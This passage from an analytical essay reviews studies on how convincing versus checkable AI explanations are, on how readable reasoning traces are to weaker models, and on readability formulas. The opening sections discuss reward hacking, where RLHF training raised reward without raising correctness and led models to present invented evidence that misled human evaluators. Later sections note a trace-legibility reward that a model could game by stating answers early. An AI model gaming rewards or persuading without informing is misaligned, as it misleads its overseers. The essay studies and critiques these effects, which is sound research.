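They then fixed the faults and repeated one of the three training runs, the one on reading with the general reward. They used a newer model whose input could fit the whole story, gave the reward model the story too, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

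Another run kept the newer model and the reasoning step but again withheld the full story. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, meaning a rise in reward without the improvement it was supposed to bring, had already disappeared, because accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That conclusion depends on a narrow definition that requires accuracy to fall. Wen and colleagues hypothesized that reward would rise without a matching gain in correctness, and a model that earns more reward while hardly beating chance still fits that hypothesis. The run shows that withholding the story keeps the model from learning the task, but it is weaker evidence that the original effect goes away.

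Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story on purpose. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long article, and that judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read the whole story either. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in software for this kind of training. I don't find the first point convincing, because their own evaluators had the article in front of them for three minutes, so a reward model with no story at all imitates them poorly. Chandna and colleagues overstate slightly when they say the paper never mentions the restriction, since a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the story isn't among them. But Wen and colleagues don't explain or defend the choice anywhere in the paper.

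The critique most weakens the claim about standard training. Wen and colleagues presented their method as ordinary practice, but a developer who could show the story to both models would normally do so. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often, or how much, ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They didn't repeat the programming run, the run with the task-specific reward or any of the human evaluation.

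The human error rates are still valid for those particular outputs, because faults in the training code affect which arguments the evaluators saw but not how well they judged them. Experienced readers with the source text and three minutes misjudged one set of arguments 43% of the time and another set, about the same stories, 58% of the time. Three minutes with the source was too little protection against well-presented invented evidence, regardless of why the model invented it.

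### Explanations that convince and explanations that help

More recent experiments compare different explanations for the same kind of answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen to be too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, and nobody had a fixed time limit that the paper reports. The formulas for $k$ and $a$ turn the two acceptance rates into separate estimates of checking and persuasion:

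| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | $k$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A one-sided argument made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones ($k$), but also more willing to accept answers they couldn't check ($a$). Arguments on both sides increased $k$ more and hardly changed $a$.

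Palod and colleagues' results don't support the second half of their description of reasoning traces as "persuasive but not informative". People who read the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, and accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. The pattern is still a useful warning against measuring only how often people accept right answers, because the trace and the one-sided argument would have come out well ahead on that measure.

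Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, give this property of an explanation a name, error verifiability: how well it lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. Their score, $v_{\text{bal}}$, sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judged it correctly before seeing the explanation. It is the average accuracy across the groups once readers have the explanation:

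$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for wrong answers that the reader first accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that the reader first rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). Explanations that persuade readers to accept every answer score 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right answers, so they average 0.5, the same as guessing.

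Nineteen students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one, and could not use paper or a calculator. A warning appeared after three minutes, and the system moved on after four. Accuracy was 83.6% with the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation. With roughly 140 judgments in each condition, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the explanations had no detectable effect. The students could work out most of the answers themselves, which left little for an explanation to add.

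Language models did the judging in the larger comparisons, and their agreement with the students was moderate (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Results differed most for wrong answers that had looked right without an explanation. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the judges caught 48% of these when the explanation came from OLMo2-7B, a small model, and 5% when it came from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. Better models may well write more convincing explanations for their mistakes, but they also make their mistakes on harder questions, where a reader would struggle to catch an error however it was explained.

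Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the explanations. On grade-school mathematics, simplified, numbered and more formal versions all lowered $v_{\text{bal}}$ for each of the three models they tested, by up to 0.08. Adding new information raised the score. In mathematics, the added information showed where the model's other attempts at the same problem disagreed, and on factual questions it was a fact-checker's notes. Text that is easier to read is therefore not always easier to check, possibly because simplifying removes repetition that would give a checker something to compare.

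A change of layout did help people in another experiment on the same kind of mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 participants worked solutions either as plain text or in one of three interactive layouts with the same reasoning. The layouts used color-coded values, step-by-step controls and, in one case, a diagram. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and find the faulty step if it wasn't. They caught 73.5% of errors in plain text, taking 64.7 seconds per question, and 80.6 to 85.6% in the interactive layouts, taking 58 to 60 seconds.

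The two results are compatible, since a judge that reads only text can't benefit from colors or diagrams. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, and people who expect errors may search harder than they would in ordinary use.

### When judging accuracy can stand in for extraction cost

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to measuring how hard it is to extract information from a text, because changing the layout raised accuracy and reduced the time taken while the reasoning stayed the same. Asking for the faulty step also matters, because a persuasive argument can lead someone to answer "correct" but can't help them find the line with the arithmetic error.

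A study that asks only for a yes or no should use equal numbers of right and wrong answers and report the acceptance rate for each. It also needs a group that sees the answer without an explanation, just as a reading test needs a run without the text. If acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by the same amount, the text has become more convincing but no easier to check.

Readers also need a way to check an answer. The people in the study by Palod and colleagues couldn't solve the problems, so a low $k$ there may reflect their training in physics more than the writing. The bank's customer is better able to check, because the fee is in the fourteen pages she has.

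*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what a fallible person can establish through a series of small checks. In its example, a conference organizer checks whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has $J$ requirements and fails at least one, checking a random requirement exposes the problem with probability at least $1/J$. More checks catch more bad schedules, but they also make the organizer more likely to reject a good one by mistake. An organizer with an independent 1% chance of error on each check will accept a good schedule 82% of the time after 20 checks and 55% after 60.

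In this scheme the organizer decides whether to accept based only on the checks passed, so a persuasive argument has no direct effect on the decision. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which several small checks are reliable enough but one large check with the same total effort isn't. People could therefore judge two explanations containing the same evidence with different accuracy, because only one can be split into parts that a person can check. The measure of extraction difficulty should include that difference, since it comes from work the reader still has to do.

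If someone has written a text, or trained a model to write it, to win approval, it is safer to ask people about key facts than to measure how accurately they judge the answer. Their judgments can become less accurate even when the evidence is just as easy to find. Asking the customer what balance she must keep to avoid the fee tests whether she has extracted the information, while asking whether she believes the chatbot also tests how convincing it was.

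## Smaller language models as test readers

Nothing carries over from one run of a small language model to the next, so an experimenter can test the same model on both letters at dozens of different limits, asking each time what balance the bank's customer must keep. These runs cost very little.

### The procedure

1. Choose the key facts and write questions about them before seeing how any model does.
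2. Pick a model and hold it fixed, including its instructions and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words.
3. Ask every question without the text, several times each if the answers vary.
4. Ask the same questions with the text.
5. Subtract the first accuracy from the second.
6. Do the same with the plain version of the text, then repeat everything with larger models or higher token limits until accuracy reaches the chosen threshold.

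The subtraction works best when done question by question. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right without the text and 70 with it. The gain of 30 could be 30 new right answers, or 38 new right answers and 8 that changed from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong suggest that the text misled the model or that the model had been guessing.

The gain also has a maximum, which is 60 here and is lower for a model that answers more questions correctly without the text. Dividing the gain by its maximum gives 0.5, the same as a chance correction that uses the no-text accuracy as $c$. Changing the facts avoids most of the problem. If the experimenter changes the fee from £12 to £17 in both letters, no model can have learned the answer in training.

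### Size, context and reasoning

A model has at least three budgets, and they limit different things.

Model size limits how well the model can use the text it is given. Context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once, limits how much of the document it can use. If the bank's fourteen pages don't fit, the software may cut off the end, which includes the schedule listing the fee. The model then can't find the fee, however capable it is. Allowed reasoning, the number of tokens the model may write before it answers, is the closest of the three to a person's time limit.

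Each combination of model size and reasoning setting needs its own no-text run, because larger models can answer more questions from their training alone, and a model allowed to reason may work out an answer without the text.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that results depend heavily on whether the test reader can reason before answering. They cut reasoning traces from three stronger models into ten pieces and gave four weaker models more and more of each trace. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, 94.5% of first correct answers from models that had to answer at once came only after the trace had stated the answer, so the test measured little more than whether the answer was in the text. When the models could reason first, 88.1% of first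 correct answers came before the trace stated the answer.

Prior knowledge mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. There, the weaker models already differed in accuracy before seeing any of the trace, and their accuracy ranking stayed roughly the same through much of it.

### Simple-SQuAD

An early experiment on simplified text shows what goes wrong if the reader isn't held fixed. In *Text Simplification for Comprehension-based Question-Answering*, Dadu, Pant and colleagues (2021) used a program they built to split long sentences in SQuAD's Wikipedia passages into shorter ones. The answer to each SQuAD question is a phrase from the passage. They called the simplified version Simple-SQuAD. The average sentence fell from 13.3 to 7.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs. They then trained two sizes of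 RoBERTa on the original passages, the simplified ones, or both in turn. They scored the models by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference phrase.

| Trained on | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| Simplified | 78.6% | 85.2% |
| Simplified, then original | 79.9% | 83.8% |
| Original, then simplified | 80.3% | 83.6% |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 2.04%, which is a rise of 1.7 percentage points for the larger model, or about 170 of the 9,880 test questions. The smaller model improved only when it trained on both the original and simplified passages, not on the simplified ones alone. The order of the two versions hardly mattered, so the extra training probably explains most of that improvement.

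The experiment doesn't show that long sentences add almost no difficulty for a model, because it trained a separate model on each version of the text, and a model trained on long sentences has learned to process them. The paper also doesn't make clear which version of the test passages each model read. A test of the text itself would involve training one model and then giving it both versions.

Even that test might have found only a small gain, because the passages were short, the larger model already answered most questions correctly, and splitting a sentence leaves the answer in the same place. RoBERTa processed at most 380 tokens at a time, so the experiment couldn't have tested a search through a long document.

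*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar null result for newer models on exam questions for financial analysts. The questions the models got right had nearly the same median reading-ease score as those they got wrong. The study concludes that plainer wording doesn't help the models, but it compared different questions, so hard problems in plain words could hide the effect. Only comparing rewritten versions of the same question would rule that out.

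### Handing over part of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace usually states its answer near the end, so asking a small model for that answer mostly tests copying. Dani Roytburg, Shreya Sridhar and Daphne Ippolito use a harder test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They give a weaker model the beginning of a trace and check whether it can finish the problem.

The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models, one from each model for each of 7,033 problems. Of these, 5,000 came from MATH (competition mathematics), 448 from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 1,585 from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. The researchers cut each correct trace after every third sentence and gave the reader each resulting opening as if it were its own unfinished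 answer. The reader could then write up to 1,024 more tokens. If it still gave no usable answer, the software prompted it for one. The study took about 6.4 million of these runs.

Let $\mu_T(x)$ be the average accuracy of the weak readers when they have the first $x$ percent of the traces from model $T$. First-order transfer utility is the average of this accuracy over all the positions $X$ at which it was measured:

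$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu_T(x)$$

Second-order transfer utility describes how evenly the help is spread. Let $h(x)$ be the share of traces for which a reader first answers correctly at position $x$, leaving out traces where it never does. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then averaged over the readers:

$$\text{SOTU}(T) = \frac{-\sum_{x \in X} h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

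The study uses 50 positions, but the invented example below uses four, with one reader and four traces from each of three models. Once the reader gets a problem right, it stays right.

| Model | Right at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
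| C | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model C first answers correctly at 50% for one trace, at 75% for two and at 100% for one, so the shares are ¼, ½ and ¼. With logarithms to base 4, the entropy is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.75, and the maximum is 1.

Model B might state the answer in its first sentence, which would earn a perfect first-order score. The second-order score is meant to detect this, because it would be 0. But a model whose traces help only in the last sentence would also get a second-order score of 0, so the two scores have to be interpreted together.

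More reasoning doesn't always make a model more likely to answer correctly. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models continue their own reasoning traces from many points, 128 times from each. Depending on the model, the chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the traces that ended correctly. In the others, it sometimes fell sharply when the model tried an approach that didn't work. A reader can therefore reach the accuracy threshold at one budget and drop below it at a larger one. Defining extraction cost as the smallest sufficient budget would miss that drop.

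Neither transfer score subtracts what the reader could do alone. Roytburg and colleagues leave the run with no trace out of the scores, so a problem the reader can solve unaided counts as a success at every point along the trace. They report unaided accuracy separately, and it was about 21% for both readers on MATH. The first-order score on MATH was 0.60 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.35 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Subtracting 0.21 from each leaves about 0.39 and 0.14, which raises the ratio between them from about 1.7 to about 2.8.

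### The correlation with accuracy

The study claims that better models write less useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models (81% on average) but came 11th for first-order utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came eighth for accuracy (58%) and second for utility. Across the 36 model–dataset pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and first-order utility was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

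That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools three different datasets. The models were most accurate on MATH (83% on average), where the average utility was lowest (0.45), and least accurate on GPQA (50%), where the reader can guess among options and the average utility was highest (0.55). Within each dataset, the correlation calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, all three could easily be due to chance. The paper's confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 doesn't account for how the result might vary with different models, because it comes from resampling traces from the same 12.

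The main text and appendix also differ on which problems the researchers used. According to the main text, they used only problems that all the large models had solved. That would make the comparison fair but leave out the hardest problems, where a clear trace matters most. According to the appendix, they used every trace that reached a correct answer, including 49,991 on MATH alone. But the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved could supply only 21,132 traces across all three datasets.

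If the appendix is right, the more accurate models contributed traces on harder problems. Weak readers would do worse on those problems no matter how clear the writing was, which could by itself produce a negative correlation. QwQ-32B's traces ranked fourth on MATH, and it may have benefited from this because it solved only 40% of the problems.

Accuracy is still a poor guide to how useful a trace is, although Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and ranked first for utility. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that, across seven models, the more accurate ones didn't give explanations that were easier to verify.

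### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces scored higher on first-order utility, with a correlation of 0.68. To check that the score wasn't just measuring length, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of it that length predicts. The remainder had a correlation of 0.73 with the original score, which they take as evidence that the score captures more than length. But a score's correlation with its own remainder is roughly $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is its correlation with length. For $r = 0.68$ that gives 0.73, even if the remainder is random noise.

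The study also measures progress through a trace in percentages, which don't show how much text a reader needs. Half of an average MATH trace is about 1,080 tokens from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 290 from GPT-OSS-120B, so the whole GPT-OSS-120B trace is only as long as the first 27% of the Kimi-K2-Thinking trace. To find out which trace takes less reading to use, an experimenter would have to compare accuracy after the same number of tokens. In one check, the researchers cut the traces by share of tokens instead of share of sentences, but the number of tokens still varied with the length of the trace.

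The controls for leaked answers are more convincing. The correct answer typically first appeared 87% to 89% of the way through a trace, according to the detectors, and it appeared before the halfway point in only 10% to 16% of traces. The correlation with the full rankings was 0.93 for rankings that used only the first half of each trace and 0.81 for rankings that used prefixes without the answer.

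Without leaked answers, however, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so its high rankings came largely from readers copying an answer. OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three datasets without the leaks. The detectors made some mistakes, so a few leaks probably remain.

Leaks would matter more if developers trained models to score well. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes such training. A model's reasoning is cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and the model earns a reward if another model can continue from there and reach the right answer. A model could earn that reward by explaining its steps, but also by stating the answer early and justifying it afterwards.

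### Agreement between readers

The ranking of the 12 models depended little on which small model was the reader. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90 (0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on the LSAT). Much stronger readers gave similar rankings. On 151 MATH problems, Llama-3.3-70B was 53 points more accurate unaided than the two small readers, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.92 with Phi-3-Mini's. Trace length may explain some of this agreement, since longer traces give every reader more text.

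The scores depend on the reader. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced Phi-3-Mini on the MATH problems, utility rose by 0.33 for models built on Qwen and by 0.24 for the others. Readers therefore seem to do better with traces from their own model family, so a description of the reader class should include the family as well as the size.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a possible reason why model family matters. They prove that when training rewards only the final answer, the wording of a trace can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language without lowering the reward, though the proof doesn't establish how far it drifts in practice. In their experiments, separate training runs from the same starting model came to use language differently. A small model could therefore fail on a trace because the wording is unfamiliar, even if no step is missing.

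### Predicting whether a weak model can check the work

If transfer utility measures how easy a trace is to follow, weak models should find high-scoring traces easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models whether traces were fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted some of the errors, and the large models had made the others themselves. Precision is the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the checker flagged. The table shows how precision and recall correlated with first-order utility across 11 of the 12 models when Phi-3-Mini did the checking.

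| Problems and errors | Precision | Precision, controlling for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, planted | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH, natural | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT, planted | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, planted | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. After controlling for length, only planted errors in mathematics and logic give a correlation that high. This result is better evidence that transfer utility captures something besides length than the 0.73 is, because it compares transfer utility with a separate task. The evidence is only suggestive for mistakes the models made themselves, which matter more in practice.

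The differences in checking were still large. On natural errors in MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of the wrong traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 35% of those from GPT-OSS-120B.

The paper describes the MATH result as holding for all three checkers, which is true of precision but not of overall performance. For Llama-3.2-1B on planted errors, precision and recall combined into one score correlated at −0.61 with transfer utility. This model was also worse than chance at telling right traces from wrong ones on planted errors, so its judgments are weak evidence about the traces.

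### When the reader is the problem

A weak model can fail on a clear text because it lacks the ability or knowledge to use it. This seems to happen on GPQA, where Phi-3-Mini's balanced accuracy as a checker was 0.54 to 0.57 (chance is 0.50). Rewording a trace is unlikely to give a small model the physics or chemistry it would need to spot a false claim.

Formatting errors can also look like a failure to understand. Phi-3-Mini gave no usable answer in 15% of its LSAT runs, even after prompting, and Llama-3.2-1B needed prompting in about 98% of its runs on GPQA and the LSAT. Leaving out Phi-3-Mini's unusable answers hardly changed the models' ranking, but such failures lower the scores.

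The study omits the strongest current models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, which may be much easier or harder to use than the full trace. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that strong readers can use compact reasoning from a frontier model with little loss, while weaker readers sometimes miss an answer the reasoning already states. How hard it is to extract information from the same text therefore depends on the reader.

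An experimenter can separate a hard text from an incapable reader by also giving the same model a plain version. If a small model can't name the bank's fee even from the one-line notice, its failure on the fourteen pages isn't evidence that they are hard to read. If it succeeds with the notice and fails with the fourteen pages, the difference comes from the text, although people may not have the same trouble with it. A reader too strong for the test produces a ceiling effect. For example, when Qwen3-4B could reason at length, the first-order scores for all 12 models fell between 0.83 and 0.98.

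## Readability formulas, word predictability and model ratings

A program can apply a readability formula to the bank's fourteen pages almost instantly, and this convenience keeps formulas popular. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) found 337 peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that used formulas to measure readability automatically and nine that used language models.

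### Three formulas and one calculation

Let $L$ be the average number of words per sentence, $S$ the average number of syllables per word, and $H$ the percentage of words with three or more syllables. Three of the most common formulas are then

$$\text{Flesch Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015L - 84.6S$$

$$\text{Flesch-Kincaid grade} = 0.39L + 11.8S - 15.59$$

$$\text{Fog index} = 0.4(L + H)$$

Reading Ease usually falls between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The other two estimate the American school grade, or years of schooling, that a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Rudolf Flesch set 60 as the minimum Reading Ease for plain English. His samples averaged 92 for comics, 39 for the *New York Times* and 10 for a standard car insurance policy.

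The bank's one-line notice has 18 words. Flesch counts a figure such as £1,500 as one syllable, which gives 20 syllables, so $L$ is 18 and $S$ is 20/18, or 1.11. Reading Ease is 206.835 − 18.27 − 94.00 = 94.6. The table compares the notice with a sentence that might come from page 2 of the long version: "A Maintenance Charge applies to Tier B accounts from the Effective Date."

| | One-line notice | Sentence from page 2 |
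|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 18 | 12 |
| Syllables per word | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 0% | 16.7% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 94.6 | 67.8 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Fog index | 7.2 | 11.5 |

The sentence from page 2 passes Flesch's test for plain English, but a customer can't tell from it what she will pay, when the charge starts, or whether she has a Tier B account. The formulas' estimates of its difficulty also differ by almost five school grades.

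Such disagreements can change which text scores as easier. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) scored simplified biomedical texts written by people and by two language models. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, the versions by one of the models, Qwen, were the easiest (grade 11.5, against 12.7 for the human versions). On the Dale-Chall formula, which uses a list of familiar words instead of counting syllables, Qwen's versions were harder than the human ones (12.4 against 9.4).

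### How the formulas got their numbers

Flesch fitted his 1948 formula to the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of reading passages with test questions for schoolchildren. The score reflects the grade at which half the pupils got 75% of the questions right. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) gives the formula's correlation with the lessons as 0.70 for the 1925 edition and 0.64 for the 1950 edition. Squaring those figures shows that the formula accounts for 41% to 49% of the variation in difficulty, even on the kind of test Flesch designed it to predict. Other researchers later refitted Robert Gunning's 1952 Fog index to a newer edition of the same lessons.

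The Flesch-Kincaid formula comes from the US Navy, which wanted training manuals its recruits could understand. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from those manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked people to fill in the blanks, which is called a cloze test. Each person did nine passages and also took a standard reading test, scored as a school grade. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. The researchers then used regression to find the weights for sentence length and word length that best predicted those grades.

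Across the 18 passages in their results, the new formula misses the measured grade by an average of 2.1 grades, even though they fitted it to those same passages. They describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. The largest miss is on a passage about the construction of rope, which the formula puts at grade 11.8 and the readers' results put at 16.1. The formula overestimates the difficulty of a passage on when to salute (9.3 by the formula and 5.8 by the results), presumably because people in the Navy already knew the material.

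Readability formulas are even less accurate for individual readers. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, point out that researchers had fitted the formulas to averages for whole grades, which hide the differences between readers. The studies also used a very wide range of texts, which inflates correlations. In one study covering many grades, features of the text explained 80 to 85% of the variation in average scores. When other researchers repeated it with only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the figure fell to between 20 and 40%. Anderson and Davison guessed that the best formulas would explain about 10% of the variation in individual scores, though nobody had done the analysis.

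They also argue that long words and long sentences mostly accompany difficulty without causing it. "Helplessness" appeared only four times in five million words from school texts, but a child who knows "help" can work it out. In the studies they review, splitting sentences and using shorter words generally did little for comprehension. The contract experiments are consistent with this, because the most harmful feature was center-embedding. Moving the embedded clause out of the middle of a sentence changes a formula's score only if it shortens the average sentence.

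### A fact on page forty

DuBay recounts that in 1935 William Gray and Bernice Leary sorted 228 elements that affect readability into content, style, format and organization. They judged content slightly more important than style, but style was the only group they could measure statistically. Later formulas also measure only style, so they leave out organization, which includes where in a document a fact appears.

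All three formulas use only a document's total numbers of sentences, words, syllables and long words, so reordering the sentences doesn't change the scores.

Suppose a bank's forty-page document includes a one-line notice of a fee and has 12,000 words, 600 sentences and 19,200 syllables. Its Flesch Reading Ease is 206.835 − 20.30 − 135.36 = 51.2. A customer with a minute to spare will probably find the fee if the notice is the first sentence on page 1, but probably not if it is in the middle of page 40. The score is 51.2 in both cases. If the bank deletes the notice, nobody can find the fee, and the score becomes 51.1.

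Scoring only the passage that contains the fact would help a little. In the earlier model of a timed search, the score might help predict $u$, the chance of understanding the passage, but it would not help predict $s$, the time needed to find it. The score would also be the same whichever fact in the passage the customer wanted.

### Word predictability and eye movements

Another kind of score uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. The surprisal of a word $w$ is

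$$-\log_2 p(w \mid \text{the words before it})$$

A word has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, and 5 bits if the probability is 1/32. Psychologists who study reading use surprisal because people tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Averaging surprisal over a text gives a readability score.

In the 2026 revision of their study, Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested it against 20 established ways of scoring readability. They used eye-tracking records from 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading the 162 *Guardian* paragraphs that Berzak and colleagues had written questions about. Each person read half of their paragraphs in the original version and half in the simplified one, and about 106 people read each version of each paragraph. In these records, longer looks at each word, fewer skipped words and more backward eye jumps indicate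 harder reading.

Comparing different paragraphs would mix up the writing with the subject. People may read about football faster than about bond markets because they know more about football, whatever the quality of the prose. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore compared each paragraph with its own simplified version. For a text $T$, an eye-movement measure $E$ and a scoring method $M$, they calculated

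$$\Delta E_T = E(T_{\text{original}}) - E(T_{\text{simplified}}), \qquad \Delta M_T = M(T_{\text{original}}) - M(T_{\text{simplified}})$$

and then the correlation between $\Delta M$ and $\Delta E$ across texts. A method does well if the paragraphs whose scores improved most are also the ones that became easiest to read. The subject is the same in both versions, so it largely cancels out.

The 20 methods were:

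- six traditional formulas, including the three above
- four statistical models trained on comprehension scores or people's judgments of difficulty
- two scores calculated from a language model's word probabilities
- two commercial systems used in education, Lexile and TextEvaluator
- six large language models, the newest from 2025, which rated each text by school grade

Most of the measures predicted the change in eye movements poorly. Many of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which with 162 paragraphs means below about 0.15. The two commercial systems did especially badly, and newer methods were not generally better than older ones.

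Surprisal was the best predictor overall. Word length, word frequency and entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next word) matched or beat the best readability methods in most tests. The formulas that came closest, Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, give scores that closely follow word length. Almost no readability methods had a detectable relationship with backward jumps, except the two that use word probabilities.

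The pattern was much the same for native and non-native speakers. It also held for the 304 people who saw the question before they read the paragraph, a task closer to looking for a fact. But the paragraphs were short, so the readers had little searching to do.

When Gruteke Klein and colleagues dropped the paired design and compared different texts directly, most readability methods looked better, especially the traditional formulas. This means the formulas partly measure topic when they are used to compare different texts. Surprisal gave similar results with both designs, although the choice of language model made some difference.

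The differences between the methods' correlations are more informative than the size of any one correlation. Simplifying the text saved native speakers an average of only 12 milliseconds per word, and non-native speakers 32 milliseconds. Eye movements also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the text, which lowers the correlation for every method.

Embedding depth, a measure of how many unfinished grammatical links a reader has to keep in mind, mostly did not predict the change in reading. This is surprising because center-embedding caused difficulty in the contract experiments, but news articles may contain too little deep embedding for removing it to matter.

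Low surprisal doesn't guarantee an easy text either. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) warns that texts simplified to a restricted vocabulary can differ so much from a model's training data that they score as harder than academic prose. In a standard collection of sentences from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition, Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the simple sentences were shorter and used more common words but had slightly higher average surprisal (5.98 bits against 5.91). Earlier research suggests that about half of those simple sentences are mismatched or no simpler than the originals, which may explain the result.

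Average surprisal also does little to show whether a fact the reader needs is buried on page forty. Moving a sentence changes the words before it, so the average can shift slightly, but the shift doesn't depend on whether the sentence contains that fact.

### Ratings by people and by models

Language models look much better when the standard is people's opinion of how hard a text is. Trott and Rivière (2024), in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, used CLEAR, a collection of 4,724 excerpts of 140 to 200 words. Each excerpt has a score based on teachers' judgments of which excerpt in a pair was easier. Trott and Rivière asked two OpenAI models to rate every excerpt from 1 to 100, without showing them any rated examples. The ratings correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Average word frequency, concreteness and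 the age at which people learn the words together explained 36% of the variation in the scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.60.

Two random halves of the teachers' judgments correlated at only 0.63. Trott and Rivière compared GPT-4's ratings with the scores from all the judgments, which are less noisy than scores from half of them, so the 0.63 doesn't show that GPT-4 judges better than teachers. The Spearman-Brown formula, the usual correction for this, gives a correlation of about 0.88 between a perfect method and the scores from all the judgments.

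In a smaller study, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found a similar advantage for models on summaries of scientific papers. They used 60 summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for reading ease. They reversed the sign of scores where necessary, so that a positive correlation always meant agreement with people.

| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
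| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
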